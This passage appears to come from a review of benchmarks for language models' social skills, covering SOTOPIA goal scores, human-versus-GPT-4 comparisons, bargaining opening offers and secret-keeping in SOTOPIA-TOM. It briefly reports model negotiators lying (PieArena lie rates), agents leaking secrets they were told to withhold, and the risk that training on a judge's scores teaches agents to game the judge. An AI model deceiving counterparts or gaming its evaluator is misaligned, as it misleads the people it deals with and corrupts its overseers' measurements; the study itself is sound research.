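| A person | GPT-4 | 5.95 (significant) | 6.53 (significant) |
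| A person | A person | 6.15 (significant) | 6.05 (not significant) |

A difference from GPT-4's score in the same column is significant here if one at least that large would arise by chance alone less than 5% of the time. People scored higher than GPT-4 in all four comparisons, by 0.80 to 1.30 points. Both leads were significant on the judge's scores, but on the raters' scores only the lead of people who faced GPT-4 was.

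That exception matters because the comparisons hold different things fixed. The first two rows are opposite sides of the same 40 conversations, so the player and the partner both change. In a bargaining task, a price that suits the person usually hurts GPT-4, so one good deal for the person can raise one score and lower the other. Comparing the first and third rows is a fairer test of skill because the partner is a person in both. In that comparison, the raters scored people 0.80 higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

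The sample was too small to settle the question. With 40 performances on each side, the 1.10 gap in the judge's scores between the first two rows could be significant only if the scores had a standard deviation below about 2.5. With a standard deviation of 2.4, a study would need about 140 performances per side to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.80. The raters' figures may rest on even fewer conversations than the judge's, because the paper's appendix lists only 42 rated episodes with human players.

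The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion, because the researchers looked for tasks that were hard for GPT-4 but not for tasks that were hard for people. If they had picked the 20 tasks on which people did worst, GPT-4 might have scored higher than people. Chance in the selection cannot explain the whole gap, though. GPT-4 played new episodes for the comparison, and its scores should have recovered if the earlier ones were low only through bad luck. The experiment therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that in 2023 there were everyday social tasks on which ordinary people reached their goals more often or more fully than GPT-4. It gives no human score for the full set of 450 tasks.

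The human players were annotators, and the paper does not describe them as skilled negotiators. Experts might have beaten GPT-4 by more. Role-players also have nothing at stake, so an annotator told to pay at most $454 for a phone may care less about the price than a real buyer would. These two effects move the goal score in different directions, and the data are not enough to determine which was larger.

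Self-preference by GPT-4, which was judging its own performances, probably did not create the gap, because it would have raised GPT-4's scores. The judge gave GPT-4 a lower goal score than the human raters did, 4.85 against 5.25. The raters, like the players, did not know which characters a model was playing, but they could have guessed from the writing. GPT-4 averaged 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and it habitually restated what its partner had said before answering.

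The human lead was also mostly confined to goals. The judge's overall scores were 2.59 for GPT-4, 2.68 for people facing GPT-4 and 2.72 for people facing people. People who faced GPT-4 averaged −0.60 for social rules while GPT-4 scored 0, and this difference cancelled about half of the people's lead on goals. Judging by the transcripts, people seem to have done better partly because they bargained harder and held on to their goals for longer.

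### Scores in 2026

Goal scores on SOTOPIA-Hard have risen a good deal since then. The most direct evidence comes from two papers that used GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, as the partner and the judge. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* covers older models, and Chen and colleagues two lighter models from 2026.

| Model | Goal score on SOTOPIA-Hard |
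|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.64 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.69 |
| GPT-4o | 6.97 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 7.92, or 8.19 with reasoning |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 8.02, or 8.09 with reasoning |

The newer models score about a point higher than GPT-4o. Different prompts and sampling settings in the two papers may explain some of this gap, but a point is a large difference on these tasks. Reasoning before each reply greatly improved models' mathematics but has helped much less here. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored below the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and reasoning added only 0.27 and 0.07 points to the scores of the two 2026 models. Researchers have also trained seven-billion-parameter models that score as high as 7.65 in the same setting, although training on a judge's scores can teach an agent to produce whatever the judge scores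 highly.

Chen and colleagues raised the scores further without any training, by changing how the conversation reaches the model. Models that can use software tools work in a loop in which they reason, call a tool, read the result and continue with their earlier reasoning still in view. The researchers presented the social task in the same form, with speaking to the partner as a tool call and the partner's reply as the tool's result. Qwen3.8-Flash rose from 8.19 to 8.66 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 8.09 to 8.41. Keeping the earlier reasoning in view did not explain the gain, because Qwen3.8-Flash scored only 8.01 when it kept its reasoning in an ordinary chat format.

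These numbers are hard to compare with the human ones from 2023 because the two measurements differ in almost every respect, and each difference can move a score by as much as the human lead. GPT-5.5's average of 7.99 is well above the 6.15 that people got when they faced each other, and even its lowest score, 6.95 against itself, is higher.

Changing only the judge can shift goal scores by about as much as the gap between GPT-4 and people in 2023. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* used three judges to score the same saved conversations, in which the small model Qwen3.5-4B played the hard tasks. Its average goal score was 3.46 from DeepSeek-v4-pro, 2.40 from Kimi K2.6 and 3.64 from GLM-5.2, a difference of 1.24 between the lowest and highest. None of the three was the judge that scored the human players.

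Scores also differ by similar amounts between whole evaluation set-ups. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.90 on SOTOPIA-Hard with GPT-4o as its partner and judge, but between 4.03 and 5.38 in *SocialRL*, depending on the partner. A model trained with the Sotopia-RL method scored 7.17 in the same GPT-4o setting. The published version of that model scored 3.00 with Qwen3.5-4B as the partner and DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge, although the two tests may not have used exactly the same trained model.

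The human and model scores also come from different partners and tasks. People in 2023 faced other people or GPT-4 on 20 tasks, while the newer models faced other models on the larger set. Chen and colleagues' change of prompt format made a difference of up to 0.47 points with the same model, partner and judge. A high goal score also does not guarantee that the plan the agents agreed on would work.

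In the experiments behind these newer scores, people rated or reviewed what models had written but did not act as players. There are therefore no human scores from the same set-up to compare with the models' scores. Chen and colleagues list human partners among the things still to be tested.

Current models have probably caught up with the 2023 annotators on these tasks. GPT-4 trailed people by roughly one point, and newer models have gained about one point over GPT-4o under the same judge and partner. If GPT-4o was at least as good as GPT-4, that would close most or all of the gap. This inference combines several different experiments, but a direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could have a current judge rescore the 60 human episodes from 2023, which would remove the difference between judges. They could then have new human players and current models play the same roles, with the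 same partners, on all 70 tasks.

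## Strategic communication in bargaining and persuasion

*Strategic communication* means choosing what to say, withhold and offer based on how the other side is likely to respond. For example, in one of the 2023 SOTOPIA tasks, a seller lists a second-hand phone at $650 with a private target of $610, while the buyer has a private target of $454. A buyer who expects the seller to push back might open well below $454 without revealing that target.

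Strategic skill in bargaining is different from both fluency and persistence. A fluent buyer can write a friendly, well-organised message about the phone's condition and end it with an offer of $454, which leaves no room to bargain. A persistent buyer might repeat "$400" after every reply, even when the seller has mentioned needing money by Friday and an offer of cash today would work better.

Strategic communication doesn't require deception. A buyer can keep a target price private without lying, and can lower the price by truthfully saying that a nearby shop sells the same model for less. Inventing a rival offer is deceptive because it is meant to make the seller believe something false.

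Recent experiments show that a model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a model sells to several buyers at once but can't negotiate at length with each. General-purpose models conversed fluently but showed an "agreeableness bias", closing many deals at the expense of *surplus*. Surplus is the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept, and bargaining decides who gets it. *PieArena* (2026) measures lying separately from negotiating results, which reveals differences that a ranking by money earned would not. Gemini-3-Pro had a lie rate of 39.9%, GPT-5.2 33.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31.7%, while models from xAI had rates in the single digits or low double digits.

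### The opening offer

In the phone sale, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes opened at exactly its $454 target, while a human buyer opened at $400. Buyers normally raise their offers and sellers lower theirs. Once a buyer has offered $454, the seller has little reason to accept less, so the final price will almost certainly fall between $454 and the listed $650. By opening at $400, the human buyer could raise the offer by $54 before reaching the target.

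Suppose the two sides always settle halfway between the buyer's opening offer and the listed price. Opening at $454 then leads to a final price of $552, and opening at $400 leads to $525. To finish at $454, the buyer would have to open at $258, and a real seller might walk away from that offer. The buyer can't see the seller's target, so they have to guess how low an opening offer the seller will tolerate.

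Human buyers often paid less than $454. A seller with a $610 target who accepts such a price falls more than $156 short, so these deals required a seller willing to concede as well as a careful buyer.

GPT-4 revealed its price when bargaining, but it found cleverer ways around disagreements in other scenarios. When a friend asked it to take turns driving on a road trip, it avoided a flat refusal by suggesting that they pull over and rest. In a scenario about a company's finances, the agents planned to keep negotiating with the current supplier while they looked for a new one.

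### Long messages and restated replies

GPT-4's turns on the hard tasks were nearly three times as long as people's, partly because it often restated what its partner had said, a habit known as active listening. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made GPT-4 overly helpful, but they did not test this explanation.

Active listening can reassure an upset friend, but it may be counterproductive in a sale, because a buyer who restates the seller's reasons for a high price repeats the seller's argument. Zhou and colleagues take the counts of words per turn as evidence that people communicate more efficiently. This measure is incomplete, since an agent that writes short messages may need more of them.

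*Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* counts both the tokens (word fragments) an agent produces and the turns in the whole conversation. Its training method, TACT, starts with a small model's message, and a larger model proposes two revisions. One shortens the wording but keeps the same intention and commitments. The other may change what the message does, for example by accepting a constraint the partner has stated. TACT then samples one partner reply to each version and measures how much that exchange raises the probability the small model assigns to the text of the agent's goal. Among the revisions that pass basic checks, it selects the one with the largest gain per token and uses it to guide the larger model's feedback to the small one.

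The table gives results on all 450 SOTOPIA tasks, with Qwen3.5-4B as the small model and DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge.

| Version of the small model | Goal score | Tokens per episode | Turns by both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 300 | 13.1 |
| Untrained, with a prompt to be concise | 4.69 | 235 | 13.0 |
| TACT, shorter wording only | 5.33 | 250 | 14.6 |
| TACT, changed moves only | 5.07 | 311 | 13.0 |
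| TACT, both | 5.61 | 281 | 14.2 |

Simply prompting the model to be concise cut tokens by 22% and raised the goal score by 0.36. Much of the model's wording was therefore not helping it. The full method raised the score more but cut fewer tokens, and its conversations were about one turn longer than the untrained model's.

Shorter messages do not always help. On AgentSense, another benchmark of role-played social scenarios, the concise prompt cut tokens by 31% but lowered the success rate from 48.4% to 45.2%. TACT reached 54.2% and used 6.2% fewer tokens than a more ordinary version of the training without the revisions, which reached 54.6%.

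### Opening offers in 2026

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether newer models still make their own target their opening offer. They compared their tool-call format, in which the model speaks by calling a tool and its earlier reasoning stays in context, to ordinary chat, with and without reasoning before each reply. In one scenario, the agent's goal is to buy a tile for about $14. Each model played 15 episodes in each format.

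| Episodes with an opening offer below $14 | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chat without reasoning | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Chat with reasoning | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Tool calls | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

A low opening helped only when the agent followed it with concessions. In all ten tool-call episodes with a low opening, the agent then raised its offer or accepted a higher price, and the deals closed at $14.50 to $16. The judge gave these episodes average goal scores of 8.0 for Qwen and 8.2 for DeepSeek, although every price was above $14. The two ordinary-chat episodes with a low opening ended in withdrawal and scored 3.

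The models' written reasoning included the idea of leaving room to bargain in both the chat and tool-call formats, but the models apparently applied it more often when they used tool calls. Even with tool calls, each model did not open below the target in ten of its 15 episodes. Chen and colleagues chose this role because the tool-call format had consistently raised its goal scores, so the counts help explain that gain but don't show how common low openings are across SOTOPIA.

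### Measuring a bargain without a judge

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test on CraigslistBargains, a collection of second-hand sales that also supplied some of SOTOPIA's scenarios. The agent always played the buyer, and another model, GPT-6-Luna, played the seller. They tested each format on 200 assignments, with three runs of each.

For these sales, they calculated the result directly from the price. Let *t*_b be the buyer's target, *t*_s the seller's higher target, *p* the agreed price and *m* = (*t*_b + *t*_s) / 2 the midpoint between the targets. The buyer's margin is

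(*m* − *p*) / (*m* − *t*_b).

In the phone sale, the midpoint is ($454 + $610) / 2 = $532, and the denominator is $532 − $454 = $78.

| Result of the phone sale | Buyer's margin |
|---|---|
| Sale at $400 | 1.69 |
| Sale at $454, the buyer's target | 1 |
| Sale at $500 | 0.41 |
| Sale at $532, the midpoint | 0 |
| Sale at $610, the seller's target | −1 |
| No sale | 0 |

This measure avoids the judge's vague choice of how many points to deduct for a missed target, but it makes two strong assumptions. First, a buyer who walks away scores 0, the same as one who pays $532 and better than one who pays $540, even if the buyer badly needs a phone. Second, if the seller's margin is defined in the same way, it is always the negative of the buyer's, so no deal can be better than another for both sides.

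Chen and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of all episodes that end in a sale at or below the buyer's target.

| Model and format | Average margin | Success rate | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash, chat without reasoning | 0.40 | 12.2% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, chat with reasoning | 0.51 | 13.2% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, tool calls | 0.73 | 28.8% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, chat without reasoning | 0.16 | 1.8% | 97.2% |
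| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, chat with reasoning | 0.38 | 7.2% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, tool calls | 0.51 | 16.0% | 95.3% |

For the phone, Qwen's improvement in margin from 0.51 to 0.73 corresponds to a drop in price from about $492 to $475. Reasoning clearly helped here, whereas it added little to the SOTOPIA-Hard goal scores. Keeping the earlier reasoning in an ordinary chat raised Qwen's margin only to 0.57, so most of the improvement to 0.73 came from some other feature of the tool-call format. Even the best set-up missed the buyer's target in seven out of ten episodes.

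Lower opening offers help explain the gain. Chen and colleagues compared the tool-call format with chat with reasoning, using only sales in which both always led to a deal. With tool calls, opening offers were lower by 3.74% of the listed price. The buyers then raised their offers by 1.78 percentage points more than in chat, and the final prices were 1.95 points lower. For a $650 phone, this means opening about $24 lower and paying about $13 less. About half of the initial difference remained in the final price, much as in the halfway example, though other changes in the agents' behaviour may also have lowered the price.

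The first amount an agent suggests also matters in persuasion. In another test, the agent asked a simulated partner to donate part of a $2 payment to the charity Save the Children. The episode ended as soon as the partner decided on an amount, so a suggestion such as "even 50 cents would help" could become the whole donation. Chen and colleagues compared donations from partners to whom the chat agent had initially suggested less than $1 and the tool-call agent had not. The tool-call agents collected an average of $0.21 more from these partners with Qwen and $0.16 more with DeepSeek. Where neither agent had suggested a low amount, the tool-call format brought no gain. A modest request probably makes a refusal less likely, but nearly all the partners gave something anyway, including about 93% in every format with DeepSeek.

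### Searching for better strategies

Researchers have also tried to supply the strategy from outside the model. *ALSO* has a list of 12 written instructions, such as to bargain firmly or to acknowledge the other side's position before disagreeing. On every turn, it adds one of them to the agent's character description. A small neural network reads the conversation so far and predicts a reward *v*_k for each instruction *k*. The method keeps a running score and uses it to set the probability of choosing that instruction:

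*S*_k ← 0.9 *S*_k + *v*_k,  probability of *k* ∝ exp(η *S*_k).

The constant η controls how strongly the method favours high scores. If η is 1, an instruction whose score is one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The factor 0.9 reduces the weight of old predictions each turn, so one from ten turns ago has about a third of its original weight. This matters because an approach that works early in a conversation may stop working once the partner has adapted to it.

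On SOTOPIA-Hard, *ALSO* raised DeepSeek-V3.2's goal score from 6.52 to 7.11 and its relationship score from 1.32 to 2.43. An older method of selecting from the same list of instructions reached a goal score of 6.92, so about two thirds of the goal gain did not depend on *ALSO*'s own selection method. Both participants received instructions, so an agent may have scored higher partly because its partner had become more accommodating.

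In *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery*, Gong and colleagues learn strategies by replaying parts of conversations. A model reads a finished conversation and chooses at most two turns where a different move might have changed the result. It proposes two alternatives to the original move, and the system continues the conversation four times from each of the three moves. If two friends disagree about which film to watch, for example, one option is to promise the other person the next choice, and another is to explain why this film matters. The system keeps the move with the highest average goal score, provided that at least one of its continuations scored 7 or more, and records it as advice for similar situations.

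To test whether the replays mattered, the researchers had a model choose among the same moves without seeing their outcomes. With Qwen3.8-Max as the judge, this version scored 6.94 for goals on all SOTOPIA tasks, compared with 7.22 for the full method and 6.62 without any advice. The replays therefore accounted for a little under half of the gain. On SOTOPIA-Hard, the full method raised the score from 5.06 to 5.40, slightly below the 5.45 of a rival method that learns from whole conversations, although a second judge scored the full method higher.

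Four continuations are a small sample for comparing moves. If goal scores had a standard deviation of 2, an average of four would have a standard error of 1, and one of the three moves would often score highest by chance. Gong and colleagues partly guard against this by combining similar pieces of advice into general advice and replaying whole conversations to check it. The agent also scored higher with only the general advice (7.13) than with only the specific advice (6.89).

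### Current models against each other

Yale researchers compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). Every model played both buyer and seller against every model. The researchers measured whether agents avoided deals that were worse for them than no deal, how much of the surplus they won and how often they reached agreement. The most effective strategy they observed was to open aggressively and then make measured concessions, which is close to the opposite of opening at one's own target, as GPT-4 did.

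A model's bargaining performance also varies with its opponent and role, however. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies supply-chain deals in which the participants have private information. As a buyer, GPT-5.2 won 37.9% of the surplus against a copy of itself but 54.7% against models from other companies. Against other companies' models, Gemini-3-Pro won 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. All 1,440 negotiations between models from different companies ended in agreement, so the agreement rate could not distinguish the models.

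The choice of model mattered more in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has 18 models run a simulated business for a year and buy from suppliers. It scores models on how much of each bargaining range they keep, and accepting the supplier's first quote earns 0.50. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.811 and the weakest, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.596. Average scores varied by 0.204 between models and by 0.051 between types of supplier. A likely reason for the contrast with the supply-chain results is that these suppliers follow set patterns of behaviour, whereas a model playing the other side can be a strong or weak bargainer.

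The models also bought little from the suppliers who conceded least. These suppliers made up 11.3% of the honest group (48 of 424) but received only 4.8% of the money spent with that group. Choosing whom to bargain with can be a sound strategy, but SOTOPIA cannot test it because it assigns each agent a single partner.

Telling an agent how to negotiate may have less effect than changing the model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought in books to give away, and Claude agents traded the books on their behalf. Anthropic then reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and changing the model affected the negotiating results more than changing the instructions did. This is compatible with the gains from *ALSO*, which keeps changing its instructions as the conversation develops.

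### Is readiness to compromise a weakness?

Zhou and colleagues count early compromise among GPT-4's strategic failings. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people tended to hold out for their own choice. The goal score favours holding out, since sharing the playlist only partly achieves the goal, while an agent that holds out gets full marks if its partner gives in.

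If neither side compromises, both can fail. In one *ALSO* example, a homeowner called Sophia has to tell her cousin's partner, Jasmine, that she can no longer stay, but Jasmine wants to remain. Without strategy instructions, the two agents repeated their positions until time ran out and received a reward of 0. With the instructions, Sophia offered to let Jasmine stay a few more weeks before leaving, and Jasmine agreed to look for another place, which earned a reward of about 0.89.

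The timing of a compromise also matters. An agent that offers to split the playlist in its first message hasn't found out whether its partner cares about the music. By contrast, in Chen and colleagues' weekend-trip scenario, Qwen gave up the weekend after learning something from its partner's refusal of the invitation. It responded to the refusal by asking about the partner's existing plans in nine of 15 tool-call episodes, compared with two of 15 in chat with reasoning. Thirteen of the tool-call episodes ended with a concrete arrangement for later travel, compared with six in chat.

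MIT Sloan describes a competition in which entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents tended to do better, and aggressive ones reached deadlock more often. This is compatible with the Yale result, because a negotiator can take a firm position without being hostile, as when a buyer offers a very low price in a friendly message.

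In the 2023 comparison with people, compromising did not noticeably improve GPT-4's relationships, and holding out did not visibly harm the relationship either. The judge's average relationship scores were 0.70 for GPT-4, 0.60 for people facing GPT-4, and 0.80 for people facing people. But each rating covers one short conversation, so it would miss later harm, such as when a friend gives in about the music today and then declines the next invitation.

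The goal scores give no sign that GPT-4's readiness to compromise left the two participants better off in total. The judge's scores, averaged over both participants, were 6.15 when two people played and 5.40 when a person played GPT-4. Human raters' scores differed in the same direction but by much less, at 6.05 against 5.89. With only 20 conversations between people, this smaller gap could easily be due to chance.

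## Social commonsense, norms and hidden information

*Social commonsense* is general knowledge of what people in a situation are likely to want, believe and find acceptable, such as that a tired driver wants a rest or that guests don't ask what dinner cost. Theory of mind involves inferences about particular people. In *MindPower* (2025), a benchmark for models that act in a physical or simulated space, it also includes using those inferences to predict and guide actions. Norm compliance means behaving within what the group permits, whatever the agent's reasons.

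Suppose an office is planning a surprise party for Ana. A colleague who mentions it to her may know that such parties are secret but wrongly think someone has already told her, which is a failure of theory of mind. Another colleague has forgotten about the party and says nothing. He follows the norm without using social commonsense or theory of mind, and he would pass a test that only checked whether the secret came out.

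### The evidence from 2023

SOTOPIA has no rating for social commonsense, so Zhou and colleagues base their claim that GPT-4 struggled with it largely on transcripts. The closest measures are the ratings for secrets and social rules, where 0 is a perfect score. The language-model judge scores both more leniently than people do, so the human ratings are probably the better measure.

| Player | Secret: judge | Secret: human raters | Social rules: judge | Social rules: human raters |
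|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all tasks | −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.36 |
| GPT-3.5, all tasks | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.59 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat, all tasks | −0.14 | −0.37 | −0.11 | −0.67 |
| GPT-4 facing people, hard tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |
| People facing GPT-4, hard tasks | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| People facing people, hard tasks | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.45 |

Across all tasks, the raters thought that GPT-4 broke fewer rules than the two weaker models but gave away more secrets than GPT-3.5. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on both ratings, though the differences are small and one or two serious leaks could account for the −0.50. Still, these ratings don't support the idea that GPT-4 had less social commonsense than the people it played with.

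In the best-known transcript, two inmates talk shortly before one of them goes to the execution chamber. Sasha, the police officer with the secret about her brother, has to persuade her friend Lily to confess, which could reduce the sentence from execution to life in prison. Lily believes she is innocent and doesn't want to confess. In its first message, the model playing Sasha reveals that her brother committed a crime and that she covered it up. Lily calls this brave but refuses to confess to something she didn't do.

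Zhou and colleagues present the episode as a model giving away its own secret too easily. But confessing first is a recognisable way to get someone else to confess, so the opening may have been a deliberate gamble. The clearer mistake is that Sasha, who couldn't see Lily's goal, revealed her secret before asking whether Lily had committed the crime. If Lily had been guilty and wavering, the same message might have worked.

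### One author or two agents

An agent that misjudges its partner may lack social understanding or just information. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, separated these two explanations by generating SOTOPIA conversations in three ways. In the Agents setting, two agents take turns and keep their goals and secrets private, as usual. In Mindreaders, they still take turns, but each can read the other's goal and secret. In Script, one model sees everything and writes the whole conversation at once. The researchers ran 450 simulations per model and setting and used GPT-4 to judge them.

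| Setting | GPT-3.5 goal score | Mixtral-8x7B goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Mindreaders | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Script | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Both models are now old, but the comparison still matters because it changes what information the agents have while keeping the model the same. Sharing the agents' private information raised GPT-3.5's score by 0.50, about a third of the difference between Agents and Script. For Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, it accounted for nearly nine tenths of the difference. The rest comes from having a single author write the whole conversation.

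The goals seem to have been the important hidden information. When the researchers reduced the characters to names, with no personalities or secrets, both models still scored about 0.7 higher if they could see their partner's goal.

The effect of full information depended on the task. In the mutual-friend task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends with their hobbies and employers, and must find out whom they both know. In one example, each list has five names, and only Jacob is on both. A model that can read both lists can identify the shared friend before the conversation starts, and Mindreaders scored about as well as Script. On a scale from 0 (the start of the conversation) to 1 (the end), the shared friend's name first came up at 0.13 on average in Script and 0.39 in Agents. In Script, a character would ask about Jacob almost immediately, with no apparent reason to pick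 him.

In bargaining, knowing the other side's goal doesn't remove the conflict. If the buyer of the antique chair can see that the seller wants $90, it learns that its $80 target is out of reach and may sensibly leave. Mindreaders scored significantly lower than Script on these tasks. Script conversations ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for Agents.

This is probably because a single author has no stake in either side. The author loses nothing when the seller concedes, and a sale gives the conversation a neat ending. Agents that each pursue their own goal have a reason to refuse, and they tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

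This readiness to agree can raise goal scores without any skill at bargaining. In the earlier chair example, the buyer's illustrative scores were 6 for a sale at $85 and 1 for walking out. A buyer who reached a deal at that price in 94% of negotiations and walked out of the rest would average 5.7, while one who did so in 30% would average 2.5.

### Why scripts teach the wrong lesson

The same researchers then tested whether an agent could learn from the more successful conversations. They wrote 269 new scenarios, had GPT-3.5 produce 1,252 usable scripts, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict each character's next line from that character's goal and the conversation so far. The fine-tuned model played in the Agents setting, without access to its partner's goal.

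The model's average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, closing about two thirds of the gap to Script, but the gain was uneven. In bargaining, the share of conversations ending in a sale rose from 30% to 93%, so the model had mostly learned to agree. It barely improved in the mutual-friend task, where agreeing doesn't help.

The mutual-friend result follows from how the researchers built the training examples. The script was written with knowledge of both lists, so its characters could name the right friend at once. The model learning from that script sees only one list, which doesn't show why the character chose Jacob. It can still learn to name a friend early. With five names and one match, its first guess would be right one time in five. In the paper's example, the fine-tuned agent asks about Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom the partner knows.

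Fine-tuning made the conversations more natural. Graduate students who compared pairs of conversations clearly preferred Script to ordinary Agents but had no significant preference between Script and the fine-tuned agents.

Researchers still train models on the output of models that have more information. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) gives one model access to a simulated user's changing mental state and has it write replies, then trains a second model, which lacks that access, on those replies. This can work if the user's words give enough clues to the hidden state. If they don't, the second model has to guess, like the agent guessing at mutual friends.

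### Asking and keeping quiet

The 2024 experiment showed that hidden information lowers scores, but it did not show whether agents ask for the information they need or protect the information they hold. SOTOPIA-TOM, the workplace extension with private messages, measures both. In one of its 160 scenarios, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer are planning layoffs. The human resources officer must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave. In a sample run, the human resources officer tells everyone about the leave, and the manager asks the finance officer a policy question that the finance officer can't answer.

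Each agent's prompt lists the facts it holds, which ones it may share, which ones it must keep back, and which role is likely to know about which subject. It doesn't list the facts the agent needs, so the agent has to work those out from a general objective. A judge, GPT-5.2, then scores four things on a scale from 0 to 1:

- disclosure: whether the agent shared the permitted facts with the right people and withheld the others
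- inquiry: whether it asked the right person for each fact it needed, through the right channel
- speed: how early it received those facts
- leak rate: the number of serious leaks divided by the number of private facts

The combined score is the fourth root of disclosure × inquiry × speed × (1 − leak rate). If any of these four factors is zero, the score is zero, which isn't true of SOTOPIA's plain average.

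YS and colleagues tested six models. In each conversation, all the agents ran on the same model. The last column of the table gives the better result from two prompting methods that make the agent reason about the other agents' minds.

| Model | Inquiry | Speed | Leak rate | Combined score | Best combined score with mental-state reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 8.1% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
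| GPT-5-nano | 0.18 | 0.70 | 10.6% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.21 | 0.69 | 24.3% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 1.5% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.13 | 0.26 | 3.5% | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.16 | 9.2% | 0.15 | 0.40 |

People did better in a small comparison. Three participants played each of five scenarios and reached a combined score of 0.84.

The low leak rates of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B don't indicate discretion, because their conversations averaged only four to six messages and gave them few chances to leak. The conversations were short partly because the models kept breaking the required output format. Every model's leak rate may also be slightly too high. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the judge's decisions about leaks and upheld 82.1% of them. The errors tended to be false alarms in which an agent had only mentioned a topic.

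Every model scored lowest on inquiry. In 79.8% of the failed cases, the agent never asked for the fact. It asked the wrong person in 10.3% and used the wrong channel in 9.9%. YS and colleagues interpret this as a real weakness in seeking information, and it could matter a great deal because a plan can fail if nobody asks for a single fact it depends on.

However, the score also penalises agents that had no need to ask, because an agent gets no credit for inquiry when a colleague volunteers a fact. GPT-5's speed score of 0.98 suggests that this happened often, since its agents typically received the facts they needed almost immediately. The speed score uses the median fact, so some of the others may never have arrived. A fairer inquiry score would count only the facts still missing after the first round or two. Conversations lasted about 18 rounds on average, but agents gained most of what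 they ever learned in the first four and seldom returned to unanswered questions.

### Making agents reason about other minds

SOTOPIA-TOM has two methods, ToM-Coach and ToM-Belief. ToM-Coach calls the same model a second time before each turn to write a short note on what the others want, what they probably believe about the agent, and who may be trying to get restricted facts. ToM-Belief keeps a record of what each participant knows and wants, and updates it after every message.

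Any organised note-taking might help, so YS and colleagues also tested a version of ToM-Belief with the same format and length that recorded only the agent's own plans. With GPT-4o, the combined score was 0.15 with the basic prompt, 0.33 with notes about the agent's own plans and 0.40 with notes about other minds. About 70% of the improvement therefore didn't require notes about other minds. The notes about plans even led to better questions, with an inquiry score of 0.33 compared with 0.27. Notes about other minds helped more with privacy, cutting the leak rate from 9.2% to 2.7%, while notes about plans cut it only to 7.1%.

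In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had small models describe their own and their partner's mental states before each reply on the original SOTOPIA tasks. They also trained a version called ToMA. They had the model propose two descriptions of the mental states at a given point in a conversation, and two replies for each description. They then simulated up to four more turns from every reply and trained the model on the descriptions and replies that led to the highest goal scores for both sides.

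| Version | Qwen2.5-7B, all tasks | Qwen2.5-7B, hard tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, all tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.26 | 5.26 | 6.11 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, describes mental states | 7.30 | 5.86 | 6.67 | 4.80 |
| Trained on replies only | 7.43 | 5.70 | 6.88 | 4.85 |
| ToMA | 7.67 | 6.32 | 7.48 | 5.68 |

Simply prompting Qwen for mental states barely changed its average goal score over all tasks, but on the hard tasks it raised the goal score by 0.60 and the relationship rating from 0.58 to 2.17. The goal scores average both participants, who ran on the same version of the model, so part of the gain may come from a more considerate partner. With untrained models of four sizes as partners, the trained Qwen agent's own goal score was 0.15 to 0.55 higher than the prompted version's for three sizes and no higher for the fourth.

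An agent that tracks its partner's mental state better doesn't necessarily follow social norms better. In the comparison by Dai and colleagues, MetaMind made Gemma4-26B much better at keeping secrets but barely changed its social rules rating, which went from −0.21 to −0.22. Their own method, DyCAC, keeps a memory of the partner's likely beliefs, desires and intentions and adapts to cultural differences in communication. It improved the secret rating to −0.22 but scored −0.23 for social rules. This makes sense if most rule violations don't result from misreading the partner, since an agent can know exactly what its partner believes and use that knowledge to lie.

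### Learning a rule that nobody states

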